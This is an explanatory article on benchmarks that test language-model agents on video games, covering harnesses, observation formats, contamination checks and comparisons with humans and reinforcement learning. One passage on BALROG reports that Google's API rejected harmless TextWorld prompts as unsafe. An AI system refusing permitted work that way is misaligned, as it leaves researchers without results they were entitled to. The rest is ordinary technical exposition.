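# Testing language-model agents on video games: benchmarks, scores, and comparison with human players and reinforcement learning

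## How a language model plays a video game, and what a benchmark measures

A video-game benchmark for language models is a standard test in which a model plays one or more games step by step and a program scores the result. Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text and answer text with text. Many current ones also accept images, and researchers often call these vision-language models. A model cannot operate a game directly, so researchers connect it to the running game through additional software. They then compare its score with those of other models, people, and systems that learned the game by trial and error. The games range from 1980s text adventures to shooters, racing games, and puzzles designed for the test itself. A headline percentage leaves out details of the set-up that determine whether two scores can be compared fairly.

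### One step of play

The *model* is the language model itself, with or without image input. The *harness*, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software between the model and the game: the prompts, a memory of earlier moves, any tools, and the code that turns replies into moves. The model and harness together form the *agent*, and a benchmark score applies to the whole agent. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) use "agent" in much the same way in *BALROG*, to mean a model combined with a particular prompting strategy.

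*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) runs 34 browser games, including an imitation of the platform game Super Mario Bros., in which Mario runs and jumps across a level towards a flagpole. The harness starts each round by capturing a screenshot. This is the *observation*, meaning whatever the agent receives at each step; elsewhere it may be a text description, a grid of numbers or data from the game's memory. The harness can then pause the game while the model works. It sends the screenshot with a prompt in four parts: the rules (Mario has three lives, and touching an enemy from the side or from below kills him), the controls, the task, and the format of the reply. It may also send a record of recent rounds.

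The model replies with one action, such as jump_right. The harness resumes the game if it was paused, and a parser translates the reply into key presses, in this case the up and right arrows together. The browser executes them for a fixed time, usually 200 to 500 milliseconds, and Mario jumps. The harness then records the game's variables, which are Mario's coordinates, lives, coins and progress through the level. A separate program, the evaluator, uses this record to compute progress and check whether the run should stop because Mario has reached the target, the game has ended or the agent has used all its allowed moves. Otherwise, the next round begins with a new screenshot. In some tasks, losing the game does not end the run. The harness resets the level, the agent continues with its remaining moves, and the evaluator keeps the best progress so far.

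The command jump_right is a *semantic action*, a named command that the harness translates into key presses. With a *computer-use interface*, the model supplies the raw keyboard and mouse events itself, so it must work out which keys make Mario jump forwards and press them together. With either interface, the model can give an unusable reply, such as a mouse click in a game that accepts only keys. Ouyang and colleagues log such a reply and ignore it. Paglieri and colleagues tell the model about the error and substitute a default move, such as standing still or stepping north. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a test on a newly written strategy game, the referee program counts invalid moves and does not request replacements.

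In *paused play*, the game stops while the model computes its reply. The game keeps running in *real-time play*, so an enemy that was three steps away in the screenshot may have reached Mario before the reply arrives. The *action budget* is the largest number of moves an agent may make in a task or level. Ouyang and colleagues set it at 100 per task.

A harness could also pass information like the evaluator's record to the model. *Privileged state* is information from the game's internals that a person looking at the screen would not have. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) forbids it, along with maps or markings laid over the picture, and cites a public playthrough of Pokémon Blue whose harness built a map of explored areas from the emulator's memory.

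A second version of Mario shows how much these choices can change a game. In *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the harness extracts the positions and sizes of obstacles and enemies from the game and lists them as text ("Bricks at (120, 100)"). Mario runs to the right automatically, and the model chooses only how high he jumps. A results table would list both versions as Mario, but the browser version tests whether a model can find a gap in a picture and pick one of seven actions, while the *Orak* version tests whether it can work out a jump height from coordinates.

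### How a reinforcement-learning agent differs

Reinforcement learning (RL) is another way to produce a game player. An RL system has a policy, a rule that maps each observation to an action, which may at first be no better than chance. The system plays the game from start to end, called an episode. As it plays, it receives rewards, typically changes in the game's score, and adjusts the policy to make actions that brought more reward more likely. It repeats this process, usually for thousands of episodes.

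Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, trained their learning agents on a game for 5,000 episodes, then turned learning off and measured the average score over 500 more. Each episode could last up to five minutes of game time, so an agent could practice a game for up to 417 hours before the test. A *specialist RL agent* is one trained this way, by trial and error on the same game used to test it.

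A language model usually plays *zero-shot*, without any training on the game or worked examples. It relies on a description of the controls and its general training, whereas an RL agent may have fallen into the first pit of a Mario level hundreds of times before anyone records a score. The language model's parameters normally stay fixed during play, so what it learns from a failed jump is lost unless the harness includes it as text in the next prompt.

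A model that plays a game zero-shot has not practiced it, but its training data may include walkthroughs and transcripts of the game, which are common on the web for popular titles. This presence of test material in the training data, called *contamination*, can make a memorized solution look like skill. Some language models do not play zero-shot. Park and colleagues publish records of expert play for training models on their games, and *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports experiments in which models learn Sokoban and Tetris by RL. Scores from models with such training should be reported separately from zero-shot scores.

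### From Atari to language-model benchmarks

Games have served AI research since the chess and checkers programs of the 1950s. The modern form of the test dates from 2012, when Bellemare and colleagues put dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, behind one programming interface. An agent received the screen as 160 by 210 pixels, chose among 18 joystick actions and collected the change in score as its reward. The aim was general competence, so the researchers tuned their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced a neural network that learned to play from the raw pixels. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes its 2015 successor, the Deep Q-Network, as the first algorithm to achieve human-level control in a large fraction of the Atari games. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes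 that the same architecture and training procedure worked on each game, but a network trained on one could not play another well. Later systems, such as AlphaStar for StarCraft II and OpenAI Five for Dota 2, applied reinforcement learning to competitive real-time games, and each was also specialized for a single game.

The first suites for language models, in 2023 and 2024, mostly used no images. SmartPlay (2023) offered six text and grid games, and GameBench, GameArena and GAMA-Bench followed in 2024 with text games. GameBench chose games that were unlikely to appear in training data. CivRealm placed agents in a full game similar to Civilization, and Cradle tested vision-language models on four video games. Late in 2024, Paglieri and colleagues combined six existing RL environments into one suite for language models, which had not trained on them. The environments range from BabyAI, a grid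 world whose tasks take a person seconds to learn, to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes years to master.

The number of benchmarks and the variety of games grew quickly in 2025. Public demonstrations of the models Claude and Gemini playing Pokémon had shown that a language model could keep playing a long game, though with a lot of purpose-built software. *lmgame-Bench* adapted six familiar titles, Zhang and colleagues used games from the 1990s with only the raw screen as input, and Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) returned to text in *TextQuests*, with 25 adventures by Infocom, the leading publisher of the genre in the 1980s. In 2026 designers have put more weight on unfamiliar games and on closer comparison with people. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) built 135 new games for *ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the player no instructions. In *DiG-bench* (2026) agents receive the same information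 as human players. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026), in *SpeedrunBench*, measure how fast an agent finishes, because completion no longer distinguishes models once several of them can finish the game. In November 2026, *Legal Is Not Good* presented a strategy game short enough to play hundreds of times, for which the researchers had registered their expectations in advance.

### Why researchers use games, and why one score is hard to read

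Games are useful for testing agents partly because they can be scored exactly. The program records what has happened, and an evaluator can read that record directly. Ouyang and colleagues expose 233 variables across their 34 games for scoring. They contrast this method with recognising text on the screen or asking another model to judge the play, both of which can introduce errors. Researchers can also restore a saved position or fix the random numbers so that two agents face the same level. Testing can be fast too, since the Atari emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the console's speed.

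Games are also useful for testing agents because they are long. Most agent benchmarks of 2024 involved no more than a few dozen exchanges between model and environment, according to Paglieri and colleagues, whereas a complete game of NetHack can take 10,000 to 100,000 turns. An Infocom adventure can take a person more than 30 hours. To play for that long, an agent has to remember where it has been, recover from mistakes and stick to a plan. Commercial games are also designed for people to learn, so researchers can usually compare agents with human players.

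A model's score is hard to interpret because it also depends on the harness. Zhang and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in the public playthrough but failed to reach the first checkpoint of the very similar Pokémon Crystal in their own test. They attribute the difference to the harness, since the successful run had pathfinding tools, screen overlays, repeatedly revised prompts and occasionally a direct instruction from a person. The comparison suggests that the harness mattered but does not isolate its effect, because the games were not identical and Zhang and colleagues also cut off runs that stalled. Phan and colleagues conclude more generally that heavy scaffolding makes it difficult to separate the model's contribution from the engineers'. Without a harness, however, a model's score may reflect misreading the screen or an unlucky choice of prompt more than poor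 planning, and *lmgame-Bench* argues for supplying some help for this reason. *GlyphBench* (2026) likewise concludes that comparisons must account for the interface as well as the model.

Scores also depend on whether the game pauses while the model computes. Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing their paused and real-time results directly, because the same 100 actions cover a longer stretch of play when the game keeps running. Luck also affects scores, and the results for most pairings of model and game in *DiG-bench* come from a single run.

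The same percentage can mean different things on different benchmarks. Researchers compare an agent's result with a *human baseline*, which may come from a beginner, an expert or a record holder. A *human-normalised score* puts random play at 0% and the human baseline at 100%. If Mario gets 200 units into a level with random key presses, 3,200 with a human player and 1,700 with the agent, the agent scores (1,700 − 200) / (3,200 − 200), or 50%. The ARC Prize Foundation uses *Relative Human Action Efficiency* (RHAE), which divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the agent needed and squares the result for each level. An agent that finishes a level in 20 actions when the baseline is 10 scores 25% for that level, whereas on a benchmark that measures completion, 25% could mean that the agent finished a quarter of the game.

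These scores cover only the games tested. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats strong performance in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements, and a high score on a single game is evidence only of strong performance in that game.

The table lists eight language-model benchmarks in their standard form. The last column gives the human result that each benchmark's score is based on, or what the benchmark uses instead.

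| Benchmark | Games | Observation | Control | Clock and budget | Human or other reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG, Paglieri and colleagues | Six RL environments | Text, or text with an image | Actions written as text | Step by step | Estimated time for people to master each game |
| *lmgame-Bench* | Six familiar titles | Screenshots, or text taken from the game's data | One game action per turn | Step by step | Random play |
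| VideoGameBench, Zhang and colleagues | Ten test games, three of them secret | Raw screen images | Key, button and mouse commands | Real time; paused in the Lite version | Timings in human walkthrough videos |
| Orak, Park and colleagues | Twelve popular video games | Game state as text | Mostly named actions; program code in Minecraft | Step by step, up to a limit | Game goals and built-in opponents |
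| TextQuests, Phan and colleagues | 25 Infocom text adventures | Text | Typed commands | Turn-based; 500 steps | Optimal human walkthrough |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | 135 new games | 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours | Up to five keys, undo, and selecting a cell | Turn-based; five times the human median number of actions per level | Ten members of the public per game |
| GameWorld, Ouyang and colleagues | 34 browser games | Screenshots | Semantic actions, or keyboard and mouse | Paused, with a real-time variant; 100 actions | One novice and one expert |
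| SpeedrunBench, Fujinuma and colleagues | Nine games | Online: screenshots. Offline: outcome of the last attempt | Online: next few moves. Offline: edits to a complete list of moves | Online: game runs during play. Offline: 200 rounds of editing | Verified human speedrun records |

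## Choosing the games: familiar titles, text adventures and newly made games

The choice of games determines which abilities a benchmark score reflects and how much of the solution may already be in a model's training data. Super Mario Bros. has forty years of human records, but it also has published walkthroughs that models were probably trained on. A newly made game has no walkthroughs, but its designers have to show that people can solve it and that random key presses cannot.

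### What each kind of game can test

Classic commercial games usually require several abilities at once, such as reading the screen, remembering where things are and planning ahead. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that the full range of games people make for one another would be a good test of general intelligence. They also list the practical obstacles: copyright, incompatible software, games that run faster than models can respond, and training data that AI companies do not disclose.

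A walkthrough helps more in some familiar games than in others. A level of Super Mario Bros. is the same every time, so a player could complete it with a memorized sequence of jumps. Tetris and 2048 generate new pieces at random. *lmgame-Bench* treats overlap with the training data as negligible for these two games, and for Candy Crush and Sokoban, because they have so many possible positions. A model is unlikely to recall a particular position, but it can still use general advice, such as the common tip to keep the largest 2048 tile in a corner.

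Existing RL environments, such as the six in BALROG, let researchers compare language models with RL agents on the same game. Several also generate a new map for each run, which makes a memorized route useless. *DiG-bench* criticizes such games for explaining many or all of their rules and for mixing the discovery of rules with vision, navigation and long-term planning. Researchers then cannot tell from a low score which ability was missing.

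Browser games are easy to run and reset, and some are small enough for a computer to solve. Fujinuma and colleagues chose the maze game Astray from the GameWorld suite partly because they could compute near-optimal solutions. This gave them an exact standard to compare agents against, whereas in other games the only standard is the best human result so far. However, most browser games are casual, so they are a poor test of how agents play over many hours.

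Text adventures test extended play without requiring a model to interpret images. They are also the games most exposed to training-data contamination, because both the games and their transcripts are text.

### Zork: knowing a game and playing it

Contamination is a matter of degree. A model that has learned from the web that Zork's lantern lights dark rooms knows about as much as a person who has read the manual, but memorizing the route through the maze gives it the answer to one of the puzzles.

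Zork I began as part of a game written at MIT in 1977, and Infocom released it commercially in 1980. The game describes a white house and the underground empire beneath it, and the player types commands such as "open mailbox". The player tries to collect 20 treasures and can score up to 350 points.

Phan and colleagues run Zork I and the other Infocom adventures from the original game files, so a memorized solution would still work. Each model plays every game twice, once with the official hints and once without. A program measures progress by the checkpoints required to finish the game, and a separate measure tracks harmful actions. The whole history of play stays in the prompt, often more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), but the models of mid-2025 lost track of it. In Wishbringer, most of them climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, which required only reversing the directions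 they had just typed. Phan and colleagues also report that all the leading models struggled in the maze of Zork I, although solutions are easy to find online.

*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) examines Zork I in more detail, with 40 runs of up to 500 moves by chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models completed less than 10% of the game on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached only about 75 points. Half of the runs used a prompt with detailed guidance from the original manual, which made no visible difference. Extended thinking, a setting that lets a model reason for longer before it replies, did not help either. A run ended when the player died, so some low scores may reflect a single lost fight.

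In the maze, Claude reasoned that "The maze in Zork I has a specific solution," then proposed trying directions systematically or dropping items as markers. The model had apparently learned that a solution exists but not what it is. Gerrits also describes ChatGPT returning several times to a mailbox it had already emptied, which knowledge of the game would not explain.

Another way to deal with contamination is to give every player the solution. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, last updated in April 2026, supplies the manual, a map and a guide to beating Zork I. Each model played only once. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 222 points in 348 actions, while a person with the same documents scored all 350 in 360. The result for GPT-5.4 Pro is unusable because the results table lists 15 points, but the commentary describes the run as the best so far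 and nearly complete.

Putting a guide in the prompt makes Zork a test of following instructions and recovering when something goes wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely until it had to climb a chimney. The game did not allow this because the model was carrying a leaflet it had picked up at the start. After Affine Layer added an instruction to drop the leaflet, the model reached 98 points. This was its best result, but it can't be compared with the other scores because of the added instruction.

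A quiz can show what a model knows about a game before it plays. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, quizzed models on specific situations in a sample of its games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of prior knowledge. GPT-4o showed contamination, mixed with invented details, on 3 of 10 questions, but played worse than Claude. In one case, GPT-4o gave the right action in the quiz but failed to take it in the game. *FlashAdventure* calls this a "knowing-doing gap", a term from BALROG.

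In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about Pokémon battles. Models have read a great deal about move types, damage formulas and strong teams, but they still have to use this knowledge to make a series of decisions against an opponent whose team is partly hidden. Competitive strategy also changes as players find new tactics and the rules committee rebalances the game, so old advice goes out of date. The argument is weaker for the single-player story, where the map and the order of events never change.

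### Checking for memorized content

These cases show that a model can know about a game and still play it badly. The knowledge may still have affected the model's score, but none of these cases measures how the same model would have played without it. *lmgame-Bench* comes closer to that comparison by testing for memorized material and then changing the game's text to see whether the ranking of models changes.

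Its clearest case is Ace Attorney, a courtroom game in which the player is a defense lawyer who exposes contradictions in testimony by presenting evidence. Fans have published the full script. The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations from the first two cases, then compared the results with the real script using Sentence-BERT, a model that converts texts into lists of numbers so that a program can calculate how similar they are. The maximum score is 1. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.86 and 0.90 on the two cases. For comparison, the real scripts of the two cases score 0.60 against each other.

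Models that reproduced the script more closely also tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.77 between similarity and game score. Memorization could explain this, but so could general capability, since a more capable model might both remember more text and reason better about evidence. Two exceptions were OpenAI's o1, which had the highest game score, 26, with only the fourth-highest similarity, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 6 despite slightly higher similarity than o1.

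The researchers then replaced the names of characters and items in the game's text with neutral labels such as "Evidence A" and paraphrased the background and the key contradictions. They also prompted the models to forget what they knew about the game, to justify each action by cause and effect, and to judge whether they were acting from memory.

Among the six models, the correlation between script similarity and leaderboard position weakened from 0.94 to 0.70 (ignoring the sign, which is negative because first place is the lowest number). A correlation of 0.70 is still large, although with six models it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *lmgame-Bench* therefore overstates the change when it describes the correlation as having disappeared. The new ranking did match a separate assessment of the models' reasoning, but the judge was o3, itself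 one of the six models. Because the researchers made all the changes together, it is unclear whether the new names, the paraphrasing or the demand for explanations mattered most.

For Super Mario Bros., the researchers shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level and asked six models to put them back in order. The best model placed about 31% of the frames correctly, against 9% for random guessing. Models that did better at this task tended to rank higher, but the correlation of about 0.71 was again not significant. *lmgame-Bench* concludes that visual contamination is negligible, but six models are too few to rule out a substantial effect. The task is also an imperfect test of memory, since an observer could order some frames from how the scenery moves.

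A further check on Mario is more convincing. Five models described the opening level, and the researchers compared each description with one from a fan encyclopedia. The closest, by o3, had a similarity of 0.75. The encyclopedia's descriptions of the first two levels have a similarity of 0.84 to each other, so its description of the second level was closer to its description of the first than any model's was. The models could not recite the first level's layout, though they may have known other things about the game.

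### Obscure counterparts and new versions

Researchers can also compare a famous game with a similar one that few people have written about. Fujinuma and colleagues paired three commercial titles with free, open-source games of the same genre: Super Mario Bros. with SuperTux, Mario Kart 64 with TuxCart, and Pokémon with Tuxemon. They used the Pokémon pair to look for contamination. Each model received a complete list of moves for reaching the first gym, an early milestone in both games, and edited it over many rounds to make the route faster. Nine models worked on the Pokémon route and eleven on the Tuxemon route.

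The models improved the Pokémon route more than the Tuxemon route. The largest gain on Pokémon was 24.4%, by Kimi K3. The largest on Tuxemon was 5.9%, by GLM 5.3, which had no Pokémon run. Four of the eleven models never produced a Tuxemon route that reached the gym. The models also ranked differently on the two games. Kimi K3 made no improvement on Tuxemon, while Inkling-Small went from last place on Pokémon to third on Tuxemon. Fujinuma and colleagues infer that the training data includes material about popular games, and note that difficulty alone would not easily explain the change in ranking.

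The starting routes weaken this comparison. The Pokémon route came from an earlier run by Claude Opus 5 in which the player's whole team was defeated twice, and Kimi K3 made its large improvement by avoiding one of those defeats. The Tuxemon route came from a script. If the script contained no comparable mistake, the models had less to gain from editing it, however much they knew about the game. A fairer test would use starting routes with a similar amount of waste in both games and repeat the comparison on the Mario pairs.

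Ying and colleagues make new versions of popular games instead. They started with 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store top charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then assessed whether each game could be played within a few minutes, written in JavaScript, scored easily, and understood without specialized knowledge such as the rules of poker. These steps left 100 games.

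Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description. Automated tests simulated play and sent any errors back to the model to fix. A researcher then played the game and requested changes in ordinary language. Each game went through an average of 4.7 rounds of revision, and the whole process took about half an hour. A player can also propose a new mechanic, which turns one source game into several variants. The researchers published 10% of the games, kept the rest private, and plan to add more as new titles reach the charts.

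In a separate study, people rated the similarity between the mechanics of the new versions and those of their sources at 86 out of 100 on average, against 17 for unrelated games. This similarity helps the suite represent games that people play, but it limits the protection against contamination, because a model that cannot have memorized the new code or levels may still know how that type of game works. Even so, none of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged more than 8.5% of the median human score across the suite. The method also favors short, casual games that a language model can program, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge cover only a small part of human gaming.

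### How ARC-AGI-3 builds its games

The ARC Prize Foundation went further and tried to remove any benefit from knowing existing games. Its designers may use only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic expectations that people share regardless of education. Players can expect objects to persist and collide, shapes to have symmetries and insides, things to fall or bounce, and some objects to pursue goals. Designers may not use letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Each game's public name is a four-character code, because a descriptive title might reveal the aim.

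Each game must also differ from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. To compare games within the collection, *ARC-AGI-3* uses program length. Suppose one 200-line program solves game A and another solves game B. If a single program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both, the designers regard the games as too similar because they share so much logic. This check is approximate, since nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program. For comparisons with commercial games, the designers rely on their own judgment instead.

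Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that shows, without instructions, what the player's actions do. Later levels combine several mechanics, because the designers wanted difficulty to come from using earlier discoveries together rather than from larger maps or obscure rules. People should be able to finish a game within about 20 minutes, and a game enters the collection only if at least two of ten testers complete every level.

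The designers also have to make sure that players can't win by luck alone. They first let a program press random keys for up to a million steps, and it must not beat any level after the tutorial. They then map the level as a network, in which each point is a distinct state of the game and each arrow is an action leading to the next state. Sequences of actions that produce the same state lead to the same point, which keeps the map manageable. From this map they calculate the chance that random play wins, or an upper limit on that chance if the level is too large to map completely. The result must not exceed 1 in 10,000. Tutorial levels can be more forgiving. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

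The 135 games fall into three groups. The 25 public games demonstrate the format. The 55 semi-private games are for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' computers, so there is a small risk that the content will leak. The 55 fully private games are for the Foundation's competition, and very few partners receive them.

The public games are deliberately easier for both people and models. They introduce the benchmark to a wide audience, and the Foundation wanted them to be clear and fun. They also leave out many of the private games' mechanics, because secrecy alone gave limited protection to the earlier puzzle benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones, a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on millions of them. The model then does well on the private puzzles without having seen them.

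The Foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number codes for colors in its reasoning, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but it can't be used to work out how much of the model's score came from that material.

The official leaderboard excludes scores on the public games because developers can study these games while building an agent, and the Foundation cannot check whether they have. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. Published results on the public games and leaderboard scores therefore come from different games of different difficulty, though both are called ARC-AGI-3 results.

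### Discovering hidden rules

*DiG-bench* also withholds the rules and the goal, but has no pictures. Its 70 games show the player a short string of characters, usually on one line, and most offer fewer than ten actions, each a single key. Experts wrote the games by hand. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Another borrows the knights and knaves of classic logic puzzles, but its knaves tell the truth when the knights outnumber them.

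Many of the games have a creative mode, a sandbox in which the player can experiment without using up the steps allowed for the level. In one public game, the player learns on an early level to build a bridge, then meets a barrier three characters wide that the bridge does not span. In creative mode, the player discovers that standing on a tilde triples the effect. The player then returns to the main game, restarts the level, carries the tilde to the barrier and crosses. The starting position in creative mode is usually different, so the player can apply the rule in the main game but not copy a ready-made solution.

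In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model tested on the full set, and Qwen 3.6 27B won one, the fewest. At least one person had beaten each game on a first attempt, although some attempts took more than an hour. The researchers sorted the games into seven tiers by how difficult models found them, which partly explains why scores fall steeply from the first tier to the last.

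The researchers tested whether discovery was the obstacle by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, with no advice on strategy. It won 69 games, compared with 18 without the description, and almost stopped using creative mode. This is direct evidence that the benchmark mainly measures discovery, since knowing the rules would not have helped so much if the games had been hard because of planning or memory. In Zork, by contrast, Gerrits's models still had to solve every puzzle after reading the manual, which explained how to type commands and what to collect.

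The researchers also rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, taking a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people. A preview version of the same model had scored 0.4% in the spring on the original benchmark's semi-private games, so much of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 may lie in interpreting a two-dimensional grid. But the text games are only approximate copies, because some of the original puzzles are spatial. They also come from the easier public set, so the result does not show how well Gemini would do on text versions of the private games.

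The same agent can also rank very differently on the two benchmarks. Prime Agent, which combines Claude Opus 5 with additional software, scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on the two hardest tiers of *DiG-bench* it did no better than Opus 5 with a minimal harness. The *DiG-bench* researchers, like the ARC Prize Foundation, keep most of their games private. However, their 21 public games cover every tier, and Gemini won a similar share of the public and private games. Results on public games are therefore a better guide to results on private games for *DiG-bench* than for ARC-AGI-3.

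### What a game score predicts

A game score would be more useful if it indicated how a model performs outside the game. *lmgame-Bench* uses Spearman's correlation to compare eight models' rankings on its games with their rankings on 20 other benchmarks. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, correlated strongly with tests of mathematics and coding. Candy Crush correlated with coding tests, and Tetris and 2048 correlated with word and pattern puzzles. Ace Attorney's strongest correlation was with a language test. The researchers left Mario out because its scores varied too much between runs.

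They also tried to predict the models' rankings in each game from their results on five groups of benchmarks: language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The predictions correlated with the actual rankings at 0.93 for Sokoban, but only 0.30 for Mario and 0.25 for 2048. The good results call for caution because each game's formula has six adjustable numbers (five weights and a constant), which can fit eight models closely without being able to predict a ninth.

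Training a model on a game is a stronger test than correlation because it shows whether getting better at the game improves anything else. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on a simple form of Sokoban. Its success rate rose from 9% to 30% on a version of Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and from 7% to 19% on a simulated shopping task. On school mathematics it stayed at 89%, and on writing database queries it fell from 25% to 18%. Models' rankings on Sokoban had tracked their rankings in mathematics and coding, but training on Sokoban improved neither. The rankings probably matched because more capable models are better at all three, rather than because the tasks depend on the same skill.

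Ying and colleagues had three annotators rate how much each of their 100 games demands of seven abilities, including memory, planning and physical reasoning. The models did worst on games that require memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. They came near the human level only on games that rely heavily on just one ability, and their scores fell sharply as games relied on more abilities. Games that demand many abilities may be harder in general, so this does not prove that models have particular trouble combining abilities.

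Pokémon battle results seem to have less in common with standard benchmarks than those benchmarks have with each other. Karten and colleagues started from BenchPress, a table of 83 models' scores on 49 benchmarks. Two underlying factors account for more than 90% of the variation in these scores, and five benchmarks are enough to estimate the other 44 to within about seven points. They then added battle results for the 16 models they had also tested on Pokémon, measured as the expected chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The same two factors explained only 27% of the variation in these results. Correlations between the battle results and individual benchmarks had an average strength of 0.45 and a maximum of 0.77.

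Standard benchmarks are a poor guide to which model will win at Pokémon, and several models with leading scores elsewhere did badly in battle. But the correlations are too strong to support the researchers' description of battling as "nearly orthogonal", or almost unrelated, to those benchmarks. The average correlation is moderate at 0.45, and the highest, 0.77, is high by most standards, although with 49 benchmarks and 16 models it is probably partly due to chance. All the language models also played through a harness that described the battle in text and could search several moves ahead, so some of the unexplained variation may come from how well each model worked with that software.

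## What the model sees and how it controls the game

The same puzzle can be presented to a model in very different forms, as the text versions of ARC-AGI-3 games showed. Every harness designer has to choose how to show the game to the model and which commands to accept. These choices can spare the model part of the work of playing, or add work that a person at the screen never has to do.

### One moment of Mario in four forms

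The table shows Mario standing in front of a wall two bricks high, in four forms. The text comes from an example in Orak, by Park and colleagues. The data from memory has the same fields as a GameWorld record by Ouyang and colleagues, with the numbers changed to fit the scene.

| Form | What the player receives | What the player still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | A screenshot | Find Mario and the bricks, judge the distance and height, choose a jump |
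| Number grid | The row 0 0 2 above the row 0 1 2, where 0 is empty, 1 is Mario and 2 is a brick | Put the rows together into a scene, choose a jump |
| Text | Mario at (100, 100), bricks at (120, 100) and (120, 150) | Work out from the coordinates that the bricks form a wall, choose a jump |
| Data from memory | Position (100, 100), speed 0, three lives, eight coins, five enemies alive | Find out what is in front of Mario |

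The text and the labeled grid identify the game's objects for the player. If a grid's numbers stand only for colors, as in ARC-AGI-3, the player must still work out which cells form an object and what that object does. The memory record gives Mario's exact speed, which a single screenshot cannot show, but it leaves out the bricks. It is also privileged state, which GameWorld uses only for scoring.

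These forms do little to track changes in the game, because each describes a single moment. In Orak's example, the harness helps by showing the previous and current positions together. They are identical, so the model infers that the bricks are blocking Mario and chooses the highest jump. The model still has to do the planning in all four forms.

### BALROG with and without images

Paglieri and colleagues compared text and images across the environments in BALROG, which between them test navigation, exploration, survival and puzzle-solving.

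| Environment | Task | Scoring | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follow instructions such as "go to the blue ball" in a grid world | All or nothing | 25 on each of five tasks |
| Crafter | Gather materials, make tools and survive in a simplified, two-dimensional Minecraft | Share of 22 achievements | 10 |
| TextWorld | Explore rooms to find a treasure or a coin, or to cook a recipe | Share of the maximum score | 20 on each of three tasks |
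| Baba Is AI | Push word blocks to change the rules of a puzzle | All or nothing | Five on each of 40 puzzles |
| MiniHack | Cross mazes, fight in corridors, push boulders or complete quests in NetHack's world | All or nothing | Five on each task |
| NetHack | Descend through the full dungeon | A progress scale based on human games | Five |

In the language-only condition, the harness describes the scene in phrases such as "a wall 5 steps ahead". For NetHack, it also draws a map with keyboard characters. In the vision-language condition, the model also receives a picture of the current moment along with the description. In NetHack, the picture replaces the character map. Earlier moments are still recorded in text to save computation. TextWorld has no pictures, so it appears only in the language-only condition.

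The published averages are therefore not directly comparable, since they cover six environments without images and five with them. The average with images leaves out TextWorld, where Gemini 1.5 Pro scored zero because Google's API rejected the prompts as unsafe. Its rise from 21.0% without images to 25.8% with them comes partly from dropping that zero. The next table gives averages for only the five shared environments, recalculated from the individual results.

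| Model | Text only (%) | Text and image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 30.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 30.5 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 18.9 | 8.4 |

Five of the seven models did worse with the picture, even though they still had all the text in most environments. The drops for GPT-4o and the two Llama models are too large for chance to explain easily. Claude's gain is less certain, because each of its averages has a standard error of about two points. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that Claude handled the picture better partly because Anthropic had trained it to operate computers from screenshots.

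They also tested whether the problem was that the pictures were unfamiliar. Crafter has flat, tiled graphics, so they redrew it with three-dimensional Minecraft models, which are common on the web. Six of the seven language models scored lower with the new graphics, and Claude's score fell from 37.3% to 25.5%. Unfamiliar textures are therefore unlikely to be the main problem, although each average comes from only a few runs.

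Models also struggled with games presented in text. In one TextWorld task, the player looks for a coin in a house with 40 rooms, and the shortest route takes 20 steps. GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 attempts. Models kept returning to rooms they had already searched and missed others entirely. Because the game described every room in words, these failures came from poor tracking and exploration rather than from trouble interpreting images.

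### Text states and raw frames

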